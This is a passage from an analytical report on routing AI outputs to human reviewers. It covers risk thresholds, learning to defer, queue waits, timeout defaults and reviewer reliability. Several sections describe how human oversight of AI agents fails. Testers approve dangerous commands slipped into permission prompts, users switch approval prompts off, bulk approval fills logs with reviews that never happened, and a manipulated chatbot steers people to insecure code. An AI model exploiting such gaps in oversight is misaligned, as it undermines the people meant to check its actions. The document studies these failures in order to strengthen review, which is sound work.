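Some studies instead report the share of errors that reviewers would see if they worked down the list from the riskiest item. For comparison, reviewing a random 20% of items finds about 20% of the errors. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), the 20% of translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, that were scored as riskiest contained an estimated 40% of the major errors. The next 20% contained another 23%, little more than a random 20% would, so the score was useful mainly for choosing the first fifth. Language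 models, not people, decided what counted as an error, so the true figures may differ.

Even a steep curve can leave too many errors in the unreviewed items. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports that reviewing the least certain half of a model's answers to financial questions would find 83% of the errors. But 4.7% of the answers the system marked as reliable were wrong, five times the break-even rate at the supplier-payment company. A team with time to review 6% of its items should choose the score that finds the most errors in the top 6%. The area under the whole curve, which *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses for corrections to two datasets of logic problems, helps when comparing scores in general.

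Meta relaxed its risk threshold to let the safest 50% of code changes through to the next automated check, up from the safest 25%. Adams and colleagues report that the system then approved about 60% of eligible changes, and they conclude that safety did not suffer. Their evidence is limited because they don't give the approval rate under the old threshold, and their revert and incident rates combine all 535,000 changes the system has reviewed. To judge the new threshold, Meta would need separate revert and incident rates for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, since a problem in that group might not show up in the overall average.

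### Fixed rules for irreversible and legally sensitive actions

Some items should go to a person whatever their score. If a wrong bank account number could permanently lose $200,000, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 10,700. The company could hardly verify that a score is accurate at that level, because it would have to review about 32,000 such corrections without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even. A rule that a person must approve every large change of account doesn't depend on the score being right.

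In other cases, a law or contract requires human approval regardless of the expected loss. Meta's rules for code covered by financial-reporting law include such a requirement. Meta also permanently bars some stored prompts from automatic merging because they have caused incidents or affect sensitive areas. Fixed rules can also reduce review. When a script makes exactly the same kind of edit each time, Meta's engineers can approve the script once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review.

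Each mandatory review leaves reviewers less time for other items. Suppose a rule requires the company to review 60 corrections a day that would otherwise fall in group C. Reviewers then have to drop 60 corrections in group B, and they catch about four fewer errors a day, which costs $7,680 if all errors cost $2,000. The rule pays for itself only if an error in the mandatory group costs more than $10,000 on average. A company can apply this test to rules it sets itself, and it should keep those rules narrow, for example by covering only accounts that receive large payments.

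A fixed rule also has to cover the case where no reviewer is free. If the system approves the item after a time limit, the rule gives no protection on the busiest days. An item that involves an irreversible action should wait for a reviewer.

### Learning to defer

The calculations so far assume that reviewers catch 80% of errors in every group. But reviewers may do no better than the model on some items, such as illegible invoices. *Learning to defer* is a machine-learning method that trains a system to assign each item to the model or a person, based on how well each is likely to do.

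Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about item A and an 80% chance about item B, while the reviewer has a 60% chance on A and a 99% chance on B. A rule based on the model's confidence sends A to the reviewer, which gains nothing. Learning to defer sends B, which raises the chance of a correct decision on B by 19 percentage points.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains how the original version from 2018 works. The system trains on past items with both the correct answer and the person's answer. If it leaves an item to the model, the penalty depends on the model's error. If it sends the item to the person, the penalty is a fixed amount for using their time, plus a further amount if they were wrong. Training adjusts both the model and how the system chooses between the model and the person to reduce the total penalty.

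Few companies have the data for this. A fraud team might review only the difficult 5% of purchases, so it has no human decisions on the rest. Training the model together with the rule that chooses which items people review can also leave the model poor at handling those items. If no analysts are available, the model then has to decide them itself.

The fixed charge causes trouble when the size of the team is also fixed. At the supplier-payment company, reviewers have time for 120 corrections a day. A charge of $100 per review would send them all 200 corrections in groups A and B, and the backlog would grow by 80 a day. A charge of $200 would send only the 40 in group A and leave two thirds of the reviewers' time unused. A charge of $160 is right for today's team, but only if the system sends just half of the corrections in group B. The right charge also changes with the number of reviewers,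 so the company cannot set one in advance that works every day. If three of the four reviewers are ill, the right charge is $800, because the remaining reviewer would not have time for all of group A. With eight reviewers, it is $32.

### Assigning cases to a team with limited time

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed charge with an explicit limit on each person's workload. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, subject to each analyst's limit for that batch. When someone is away, a manager can change the limits without retraining the models. The system needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is all that most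 companies have.

The researchers tested the system on a public dataset of one million artificial bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided the alerts among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application. The researchers created six scenarios by varying the number of alerts and the relative penalty for false alarms and missed fraud, and ran each scenario 25 times with different training data and workload limits.

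On average, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. Based on the averages for each scenario, its costs were about 9% lower than an older learning-to-defer method's and about 13% lower than random assignment's. It was significantly better than the older method in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment, and its predictions of which analyst would be right were worse than guessing.

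These results show that workload limits and differences between reviewers can be handled together, but the size of the saving may not carry over to a real team. The researchers simulated the analysts and had the classifier decide only about a tenth of the alerts, whereas a company could let it decide many more. Alves and colleagues also point out that if the best analyst gets the hardest cases, that person's error rate rises and their performance looks worse. They suggest giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases to make comparisons fair.

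More recent work automatically sets the penalty for using human time. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that the best policy gives each item to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a penalty for their time, called a shadow price. With one model and one person who is always at least as accurate, the person should get the items where their advantage is largest, which are not necessarily the items where the model is least certain.

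As their system works, it raises a penalty on assigning items to anyone who has received more than their share, so the next items tend to go elsewhere. In tests on images, text and tables, including one with a human annotator, this produced fewer errors than random assignment at every workload split the researchers tried. Waiting to assign 100 items together improved the results slightly in one test but delayed the assignments. However, the system received the correct answer soon after every decision, including those it left to a model. A company usually learns whether an unreviewed item was correct much later, if at all.

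*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem in a setting where the system learns the correct answer only for items it sends to a person, and only once that person has finished. If the model happens to be right on the first few reviewed items, a simple system may treat it as reliable, stop sending similar items and never get the reviews that would correct the mistake. The paper's algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, and sends more items to people until it has enough evidence. It also requires a stronger reason to request a review when the queue is long. Training such systems still takes many human decisions, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes ways to train them with far fewer.

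For many teams, a simpler method is probably enough. If reviewers have similar skills, the team can measure their detection rate for each kind of item and use it in the ranking by loss prevented per minute. This keeps items that people cannot judge out of the queue. Learning to defer helps more when reviewers differ in expertise and the company has a long record of their decisions. Alves and colleagues had about 2,900 decisions for each analyst. A reviewer at the supplier-payment company would need almost 100 working days to make that many.

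## Staffing the queue and setting its rules

The supplier-payment company catches the most errors when it fills all 120 review slots with the riskiest corrections. That works if someone ranks the day's corrections once and reviewers work down the list. If corrections arrive at random and each needs a prompt answer, filling every slot makes the queue grow without limit.

### How long items wait

Little's law links the length of a queue to the waiting time:

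average number waiting = arrivals per hour × average wait in hours

If corrections wait 25 minutes on average and 22 arrive each hour, about nine are waiting at any time, which is roughly the number that arrived in the last 25 minutes. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds whatever order reviewers work in, provided the queue isn't steadily growing or shrinking. A team that logs only its arrivals and backlog can therefore work out its average wait.

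Predicting the wait in advance takes a model of arrivals and review times. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed system of runtime controls for AI agents, uses the standard one. Items arrive independently of one another, review times vary widely around their average, and whichever reviewer is free takes the next item. The average wait is then:

average wait = chance that every reviewer is busy ÷ (reviews possible per hour − arrivals per hour)

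The company's four reviewers can each do six reviews an hour, or 24 in total. With 22 arrivals an hour, all four are busy 82% of the time, so the average wait is 0.82 ÷ (24 − 22) hours, or about 25 minutes. The table also shows *utilisation*, which is the arrival rate divided by the reviewers' combined maximum rate.

| Arrivals an hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting | Share waiting over an hour |
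|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 75% | 5 minutes | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| 22 | 92% | 25 minutes | 9 | 11% |
| 23 | 96% | 55 minutes | 21 | 33% |
| 24 | 100% | no stable average | grows | grows |

Random arrivals leave reviewers idle at some times and overloaded at others, and they can't save idle minutes in the morning for a burst in the afternoon. At 24 arrivals an hour, they have no spare time to make up for those lost minutes, so the backlog keeps growing. At 23 an hour, a queue that starts empty and carries over from day to day takes several weeks of five-hour days to reach its long-run average length, so waits during a one-week trial would be much shorter than they will be later.

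The company can shorten waits by escalating less, but it loses the value of the reviews it skips. Suppose all corrections arrive during the reviewers' five hours. Escalating 22 an hour instead of 24 means ten fewer group B reviews a day, which costs $1,450 at the previous section's shadow price of $145 per review. Escalating only 18 an hour costs $4,350 a day. With a fifth reviewer, the company could keep escalating 24 an hour with an average wait under six minutes.

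Sharing one queue among the reviewers also shortens waits. If the system assigned each correction to a named reviewer on arrival, corrections arriving at 22 an hour would wait an average of 110 minutes instead of 25, because some reviewers would sit idle while others had a backlog. A team that needs specialists for some items should therefore reserve only those items for them.

Real waits can be shorter or longer than the formula predicts. If every review took exactly ten minutes, waits would be roughly half as long. An agent that submits 50 changes at once breaks the assumption of independent arrivals and makes waits longer.

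When a team is near full capacity, slightly longer reviews make waits much longer. If reviews take ten and a half minutes instead of ten, the average wait at 22 arrivals an hour rises from 25 minutes to 64. *Queue & AI* (2026) builds this effect into a model of how long a reviewer should spend on each AI output. In the model, reviewers skip outputs below a certain risk threshold, and each doubling of the risk above it adds the same amount of review time. The model penalizes each minute of review by the extra waiting it causes for everything else in the queue, so the threshold rises as the team gets busier.

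### A threshold that moves with the queue

A fixed threshold sends the same share of items to reviewers whether they are idle or an hour behind. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) derives a threshold that changes with the backlog and the AI's current reliability.

When an item arrives, the system knows its risk score, how many items are already waiting or under review, and whether the AI is in a reliable or an unreliable spell. If the system automates the decision, it incurs the expected cost of an error. If it escalates, it pays for a review and makes the queue one item longer. The best rule is to escalate when:

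expected cost of automating ≥ cost of a review + cost of lengthening the queue by one

The last term compares two futures that differ only by one extra item in the queue. It includes the delay to other items and the cost of having to automate later items because the queue is longer. To calculate it, Wang and Rachev start by assuming that all future costs are zero. They then look ahead by one event (an arrival, a finished review or a change in reliability), update the costs, and repeat until they settle. The result is a table with one threshold for each combination of queue length and reliability, so the live system only has to look up the threshold.

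The cost of lengthening the queue is a shadow price, like the $145 for a daily batch, except that it changes from minute to minute. At the supplier-payment company, where a review prevents 80% of the expected loss, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Cost of lengthening the queue by one | Threshold | Groups escalated |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.6% | A, B and C |
| $100 | 7.2% | A and B |
| $400 | 26% | A |

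When the reviewers are idle, the company can send them corrections from group C. Since 160 of those arrive every hour, the queue fills within minutes and the threshold rises again.

Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold never falls as the backlog grows. The proof requires the total cost to be convex, meaning that each additional item in the queue adds at least as much cost as the one before. They only sketch this step, arguing that the total is convex because the system always takes the lower-cost option of two, each with a convex cost. The minimum of two convex costs is not always convex, but it is here because both options follow the same cost curve, shifted by one item and a fixed amount. Their conclusion is therefore probably right, and it agrees with older results on admitting customers to queues.

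The effect of unreliability is harder to establish. When the AI starts making more errors, automating becomes riskier, which is a reason to lower the threshold and escalate more. But if the higher error rate is likely to last, many more risky items will arrive, which is a reason to raise the threshold and save reviewers' time. Wang and Rachev's proof that the threshold falls assumes that the first effect is at least as large as the second for every item and every queue length. That is an assumption about the *value function*, the total future cost that the model calculates. A manager can't check it against arrival rates and error costs without first solving the whole model, and the solution would already show whether the threshold falls.

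The assumption is also stricter than it looks. In the paper's simulation, a bad spell doubles the cost of automating an item, but that cost is always zero for an item with a risk score of zero. The assumption therefore requires that a bad spell never raises the cost of lengthening the queue, which would rule out the second effect. The threshold did fall in the simulation, so the policy may well be right, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

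### When no threshold is enough

Some organisations set a risk level above which the system may never decide alone. Wang and Rachev show that this rule creates a minimum workload for reviewers. If that workload exceeds their capacity on average, either the queue grows without limit or the system breaks the rule, whatever threshold it uses.

Suppose the supplier-payment company requires review of every correction with more than a 15% risk of error. On a normal day, the rule covers only the 40 corrections in group A. On a bad day, the error rate in group B doubles to 20%, so the rule covers 200. If one day in five is bad, the average is 72 reviews a day, well within the capacity of 120. If more than half of all days are bad, the average exceeds 120 and no threshold can satisfy the rule. The company then has to hire reviewers, improve the model or let it propose fewer corrections.

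A stable queue can still be too slow. Each bad day leaves 80 corrections unfinished, and clearing them takes all the spare time on the next good day. After two bad days in a row, the last corrections wait two more days. If the payment run is every evening, the company needs enough reviewers to handle a bad day, and an average of 72 is little help in planning for that.

### What the simulation found

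Wang and Rachev tested their policy on a simulated content-moderation service with five reviewers and ten new items a minute. They compared three policies over 10,000 simulated minutes. The AI became unreliable every 20 minutes on average and stayed that way for about five minutes. Each review cost 2 units, and each item in the queue cost 0.5 units a minute.

| | Fixed threshold | Adjusts to backlog | Adjusts to backlog and reliability |
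|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 58.37 | 27.00 | 26.05 |
| Average queue length | 0.22 | 5.78 | 6.14 |
| Severe error rate | 40.85% | 4.65% | 2.54% |

The full policy cost 55.4% less than the fixed threshold, and nearly all of that saving came from adjusting to the backlog. Adjusting to reliability as well cut costs by only another 3.5% but almost halved the severe error rate.

The headline saving is not credible, because the fixed threshold was set badly. An average of 0.22 items waiting or under review implies that the fixed policy escalated only about 3% of items and left the reviewers idle most of the time, yet the paper attributes "massive queues" to it. By the paper's own formulas, a fixed threshold near 0.3 would cost about 23 units a minute, less than the policy reported as optimal. (This assumes the reported costs are per minute, which fits the figure for the fixed threshold.)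 An optimal policy can't cost more than a fixed one, so at least one of the reported numbers must be wrong. The paper also gives the total capacity as 7.5 items a minute, but five reviewers at 1.2 items each can handle only six.

Two assumptions in the simulation further favour the full policy. The simulated system detects immediately when the AI becomes unreliable, whereas a real monitor would have data from only about 50 items before an average bad spell ended. The simulated reviewers also never make mistakes, however long the queue. If accuracy falls with load, as the next section discusses, escalating more items in a bad spell helps less.

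Without solving the full model, a team can raise its threshold in two or three steps as the backlog grows and check whether waits stay within its limits. Lowering the threshold during a bad spell makes sense only if reviewers have spare time when the spell begins.

### When nobody answers in time

Every queue with a deadline needs a default for items that nobody reviews in time. The system can deny the action, allow it, hold it until someone answers, or let it go ahead and undo it later if a reviewer objects.

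Besanson gives each kind of escalation a *reversibility window*, the time within which people can still undo the action without mounting losses. If no one can answer within the window, the system refuses the action. In one of his examples, a purchasing agent needs a manager's approval for any order of €50,000 or more. The manager can approve, refuse or change the order, and a changed order goes through the automatic checks again. If the manager doesn't answer within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order. The agent can try another plan after the manager refuses, but in Besanson's algorithm a timeout ends the agent's whole run, so a slow answer can waste more work than a refusal.

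Besanson thinks allowing by default conflicts with the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. This default is also risky because an attacker or a faulty model is most likely to get something through during busy periods.

He judges an escalation queue by whether its average wait exceeds the window, which is too lenient. At 18 arrivals an hour, the supplier-payment company's average wait is five minutes, half the 600-second window in his example. But 19% of corrections would wait more than ten minutes before anyone opened them, and at 22 arrivals an hour 59% would. (The shares would be somewhat lower if expired items left the queue.) The review itself then takes more time. A team should therefore set its staffing by the share of items answered before the deadline.

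Besanson's suggestions for a queue that is too slow include adding staff, blocking some actions outright and escalating earlier. Escalating earlier gives people more time for each item, but it backfires if the system also escalates more items. He also recommends telling the agent its limits in advance so that it attempts fewer forbidden actions. He argues that halving the escalations can help a saturated team more than hiring. By his formula, halving the company's 22 arrivals an hour would cut the average wait from 25 minutes to under one, while a fifth reviewer would cut it to about three, and either would be enough for most purposes.

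Refusing a correct correction also costs the company money, say $100 in rework and late payment. If an error costs $2,000, refusing is cheaper than allowing when the risk of error is above 100 ÷ 2,100, or 4.8%. This favours refusing unanswered corrections in groups A and B. For a correction in group C that a fixed rule sent to the queue, allowing would be cheaper if an error cost $2,000, but not if it cost $20,000. Refusals may also add to the queue, because a supplier whose new account number the system rejected will send it again.

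Refusing an action can also be unsafe. If the system rejects a genuine change of bank account and then pays the old account, the money may go to an account the supplier has closed. The company has to hold the payment as well as the change. Holding suits actions that lose little by waiting, but each held action needs an expiry date and an owner. A code change that waits for two weeks may no longer fit the code around it, and reviewing it then wastes the reviewer's time.

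Letting an action go ahead and undoing it later works for a code change behind a switch that engineers can turn off, or for a database entry that no payment has used yet. The deadline for review is then the point when the action becomes hard to undo. If the review hasn't happened by then, the system should pause whatever comes next, such as the payment run. Otherwise, the system allows unreviewed actions by default, even though nobody chose that rule.

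### Low-priority items

Reviewers usually take the riskiest item first. This changes which items wait longest, but it doesn't change the average wait if all reviews take equally long. Suppose 22 items arrive an hour, 8 from group A and 14 from group B. Putting group A first cuts its average wait from 25 minutes to 3 and raises group B's to 37, but the overall average stays at 25. If high-priority items alone fill the reviewers' time, the rest are never reviewed.

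*Ageing* prevents this by raising an item's priority the longer it waits. For example, the company could rank corrections by the loss that a review is expected to prevent ($800 in group A and $160 in group B) plus $80 for each hour in the queue. After eight hours, a correction from group B would then have the same priority as a new one from group A.

Ageing, which raises an item's priority the longer it waits, doesn't add reviewer capacity, so each old low-risk item that a reviewer opens delays a riskier one. That is reasonable if delay does harm, as when a supplier can't be paid until someone decides. It makes no sense for items that have already taken effect and can no longer be undone, because reviewing them prevents less harm as time passes. Those items should leave the queue at a set age, with a record that nobody reviewed them. If many items expire, the threshold for sending items to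 review is too low for the number of reviewers.

### Surges and bulk approval

A surge in escalations creates a backlog that lasts much longer than the surge itself. Suppose the company normally escalates 110 corrections a day and its reviewers can finish 120. If 240 arrive one Monday, 120 are left over at the end of the day. Reviewers can then reduce the backlog by only ten a day, so clearing it takes 12 more working days. If the normal load were 90 a day, it would take four.

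One protection is a hard limit on review hours, which prevents managers from demanding that the team finish everything by the evening and so spend less time on each item. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) designs such a limit for institutions that receive large volumes of AI-written submissions and shows that it keeps the reviewers' workload bounded however much arrives. But the unfinished work moves to the backlog, which stays bounded only if the institution also controls what it admits. It can raise the admission threshold, reduce how much each submitter may send, or charge more to exceed that allowance.

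The right response to a surge depends on its cause. If the company has more invoices than usual, raising the threshold removes the least risky corrections from the review queue. If the model has started making more mistakes, the same step lets more errors through. Both causes look alike on a chart of queue length, so someone should review a few dozen of the new items before changing anything. If the model is causing the surge, stopping it or holding its output is better than raising the threshold.

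A team that has fallen far behind may approve its whole backlog at once. Suppose 600 corrections from group B have piled up. Approving them together takes a minute but lets through 60 errors. Reviewing them would take the four reviewers five full days and catch 48 of those errors, preventing $96,000 in losses. The team probably can't spare five days, but it can rank old and new corrections together and review the most valuable ones first.

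A named manager can decide to release or refuse the rest, and the log should show that no one reviewed them individually. Bulk approval has the same effect as allowing by default, except that the log contains 600 human approvals that never happened. Anyone who later uses the log to measure the model's accuracy will count the 60 errors as correct.

Reviewers can legitimately approve many items at once when one check covers them all. If 300 corrections add the same new country code to telephone numbers, a reviewer can verify the code once, confirm that nothing else in those records changes, and approve the group.

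### Dividing a budget between people and agents

A manager also has to decide how much to spend on people and on agents. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates this choice. Each simulated project runs for two years in weekly steps. New features arrive at random, developers and agents build them, and both introduce bugs. Tests, AI code reviewers and AI security auditors find some of the bugs, and developers and agents fix some of those. At each release, every bug still in the code, found or not, reaches users and costs money.

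Developers first make time to talk with one another, then to supervise agents, which takes up to 2.5 hours a week for each agent. They then turn to proposals for architectural changes to the software and escalations from agents, which arise from 1% to 3% of the agents' work. They write code and fix bugs in whatever time is left. If escalations pile up, the agents work more slowly and make more mistakes.

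A search program looked for the cheapest team that could keep up with the incoming features under each of 432 combinations of assumptions. Herbold compared these teams with the best all-human teams, leaving out the fastest projects because no all-human team could keep up with them.

| Assumed agents | Mixed team cheaper | Median cost of human-only team relative to mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 55.6% of scenarios | 1.11 times |
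| Medium capability | 87.7% | 3.35 times |
| High capability | 98.8% | 6.13 times |
| Low capability at a very high price | 44.4% | 0.93 times |

Better agents were worth their higher price because they introduced fewer bugs. On average, the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs and 28% on building features. With medium or high-capability agents, developers spent 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. Most of these teams spent more on developers than on agents, with a median of 32 cents on agents for every dollar on developers.

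The emphasis on finding bugs comes largely from the costs Herbold assigns to them. For ordinary business software, he assumes that 44% of bugs are major and cost $300,000 each if they reach users, a figure based on estimates of what an hour's downtime costs for a critical system. Another 7% are security bugs at $1 million each. The average escaped bug therefore costs about $200,000, more than the $150,000 yearly salary of a mid-level developer. Many bugs that programmers label "major" never stop a whole system for an hour, and attackers never exploit most security bugs. If escaped bugs cost less than he assumes, the cheapest team would probably spend less on checking.

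The simulation may also overstate how well AI reviewers find bugs. Herbold assumes that an AI reviewer can detect 75% to 89% of bugs under ideal conditions, based on a test of whether a model judges whole changes correctly. The models in Kumar's benchmark found less than a third of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Herbold also assumes that a bug missed in the first inspection is no harder to find in the second, which he calls optimistic.

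For planning review capacity, the largest omission in Herbold's simulation is that no person in a mixed team reads the ordinary code changes. Herbold finds that one developer working ten hours a week with agents can deliver 75 features a week. For human-only teams, he assumes that a mid-level developer takes 37 minutes to review one feature. At that rate, reviewing all 75 would take about 46 hours a week, so a team that requires human approval of every change would need more than one full-time person for review alone. The simulation also runs in weekly steps, so it can't show how long an escalation waits within a week or whether people would answer in time.

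Herbold treats the model as validated because costs respond to each assumption in the expected direction. This shows that the program behaves as he designed it, but only data from real projects could show that its forecasts are accurate, and he leaves that test to future work. The search also rarely found a single best team. In the median scenario, 62 teams had costs too close to tell apart, so a manager should not copy the exact numbers of any one team.

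The simulation is more useful for finding which assumptions matter. Raising the price of escaped bugs from the lowest to the highest level multiplied the cost per feature by about 73, whereas the developers' skill level changed it by only about 10%. Herbold has published the code, so a team can enter its own bug costs and detection rates, add the hours it spends reading changes, and see whether the recommended staffing changes. If it does, the team should measure those inputs before it hires reviewers or buys more agents.

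## Keeping human judgments reliable

The calculations so far assume that reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. If that rate fell to 60% at the supplier-payment company, the four reviewers would catch about 17 errors a day instead of 22, which would cost $11,200. The drop would not show up in the log, because approving a wrong correction leaves the same entry as approving a right one.

Reviewers miss errors because they are tired, go along with the machine's suggestion, see errors so rarely that they stop expecting them, or lack the information to judge. A team has to find out which of these causes applies, because a rest break won't help a reviewer who can't see the source document.

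### When errors are rare

Psychologists study rare errors with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people who expect to find nothing look at fewer objects, decide faster that no target is there and become less willing to report one, so their false alarms fall too.

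The effect also appears in experts doing their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's breast-screening workload, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same cases in a setting where cancer was common, and they missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than radiologists had during routine work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a miss rate of up to 30%, citing this experiment.

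None of these studies involved code or invoices, so their miss rates don't carry over. Reviewers of code and invoices probably also miss more errors when errors are rare, because someone who has approved 50 correct items in a row can stop looking early. Sorting by risk gives some protection because it makes errors more common among the items reviewed. Of the 120 corrections the company's reviewers open each day, 28 (23%) are wrong, compared with 3% of all corrections.

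The effect matters more when reviewers open low-risk items. In group C, where 2% of corrections are wrong, a $15 review pays for itself only if reviewers catch at least 37.5% of the errors. In a random audit of group D, where 0.8% are wrong, missed errors would make the group look safer than it is. A better model could also lower the detection rate, since reviewers would see fewer errors.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. Detection increased only when they inserted bursts of frequent targets and told people whether they had been right, and false alarms increased too.

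### Fatigue and habit

The evidence on tiredness is mixed. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six laboratory studies in which 8 to 22 people read 27 to 100 medical images, and reports that detection dropped as sessions went on. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, which covers 360 specialists and more than a million women, found no such drop in real screening. The share of cancers detected stayed the same over 200 cases after a break of at least 20 minutes.

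The real-world study deserves more weight for trained people doing familiar work. However, specialists may take a break when they notice they are tired, which would hide some of the decline. Readers in Britain's screening programme read about two cases a minute, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, so 200 cases take less than two hours. A reviewer who compares invoices for five hours could still get worse.

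People who approve a coding agent's commands seem to lose attention much sooner. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

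Anthropic was testing an alternative to its own permission prompts, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own code. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Tiredness, habit and the rarity of dangerous commands could each explain the result, and the experiment can't separate them.

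Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were bad. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do push back on some requests, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

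Users sometimes turn off approval prompts because there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool should not treat it as permission to approve similar actions automatically. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them have probably switched from approving each step to watching the whole task.

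### Deference to the machine

A rested reviewer with a clear view of the item may still accept a wrong suggestion because a machine made it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls this tendency automation bias and requires high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of it.

Making people aware that AI can be wrong may not stop them from relying on it too much. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues with 76 participants, in which a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an outdated hashing method that attackers can break. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' reliance on ChatGPT. In an earlier experiment with 47 participants, those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their code as more secure. Another study, with 58 participants, found only marginal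 differences on a single task, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the task.

Those participants were writing code, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of a review written by a language model. They found more minor problems, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones or save time. The AI review had drawn their attention to the places it mentioned. This form of deference is easy to overlook, because a reviewer can disagree with every comment and still check only the places the comments mention.

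Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code does not clearly help. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated and varied which parts they labelled for each participant. Participants looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer. Many said they also read it more thoroughly, but the length of their eye movements, which shows how closely someone scans, did not change. The researchers didn't measure how many faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful.

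Jarmak cites a study of pathologists in which time pressure made errors from following the AI more severe but not more frequent. A team that counts only how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions would miss such an effect.

### Too little context

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of missing context. Its 35 participants, from students to professional developers, each programmed one small Java task alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in both solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

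| | Own code | Code written with AI | Code never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked places with no planted error | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Most reviewers are in the same position as those in the last column, who missed a third of the errors in a single short method even though they knew it contained some and had a description of what it should do. Real changes are longer, and nobody tells the reviewer that they contain an error.

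The middle column probably overstates how well developers can check what an AI wrote for them. Of the errors participants found in that code, they said they found 34% by remembering the original, which had passed the researchers' tests. When the AI itself makes the mistake, the developer has no correct version to remember.

Reviewers who lack context may rely on indirect evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Permission prompts can also lack context. In 31 of the 290 reports about agents and files, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

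### Disagreement and a modelled reviewer

Even well-informed reviewers can disagree about what counts as wrong. The usual measure is *kappa*, which compares how often reviewers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

An example from Jarmak shows why the correction matters. Two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 items. They both approve 85 and both reject five, so they agree on 90%. But if each had approved 90 items at random, they would still have agreed on 82% on average. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

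In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) measured how well three simulated reviewers agreed on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The reviewers were language models, one instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and each classified every action as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Some of this disagreement came from the different attitudes to risk that Turan gave the reviewers, so the kappa can't be used to predict how much real reviewers would disagree.

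A team that finds low agreement among its own reviewers should first check whether they apply the same rule. If one accepts a new account number from a signed letter and another insists on a phone call, a written rule will help more than training. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because two reviewers who approve everything always agree. (A later section covers how to keep disagreements in the labels.)

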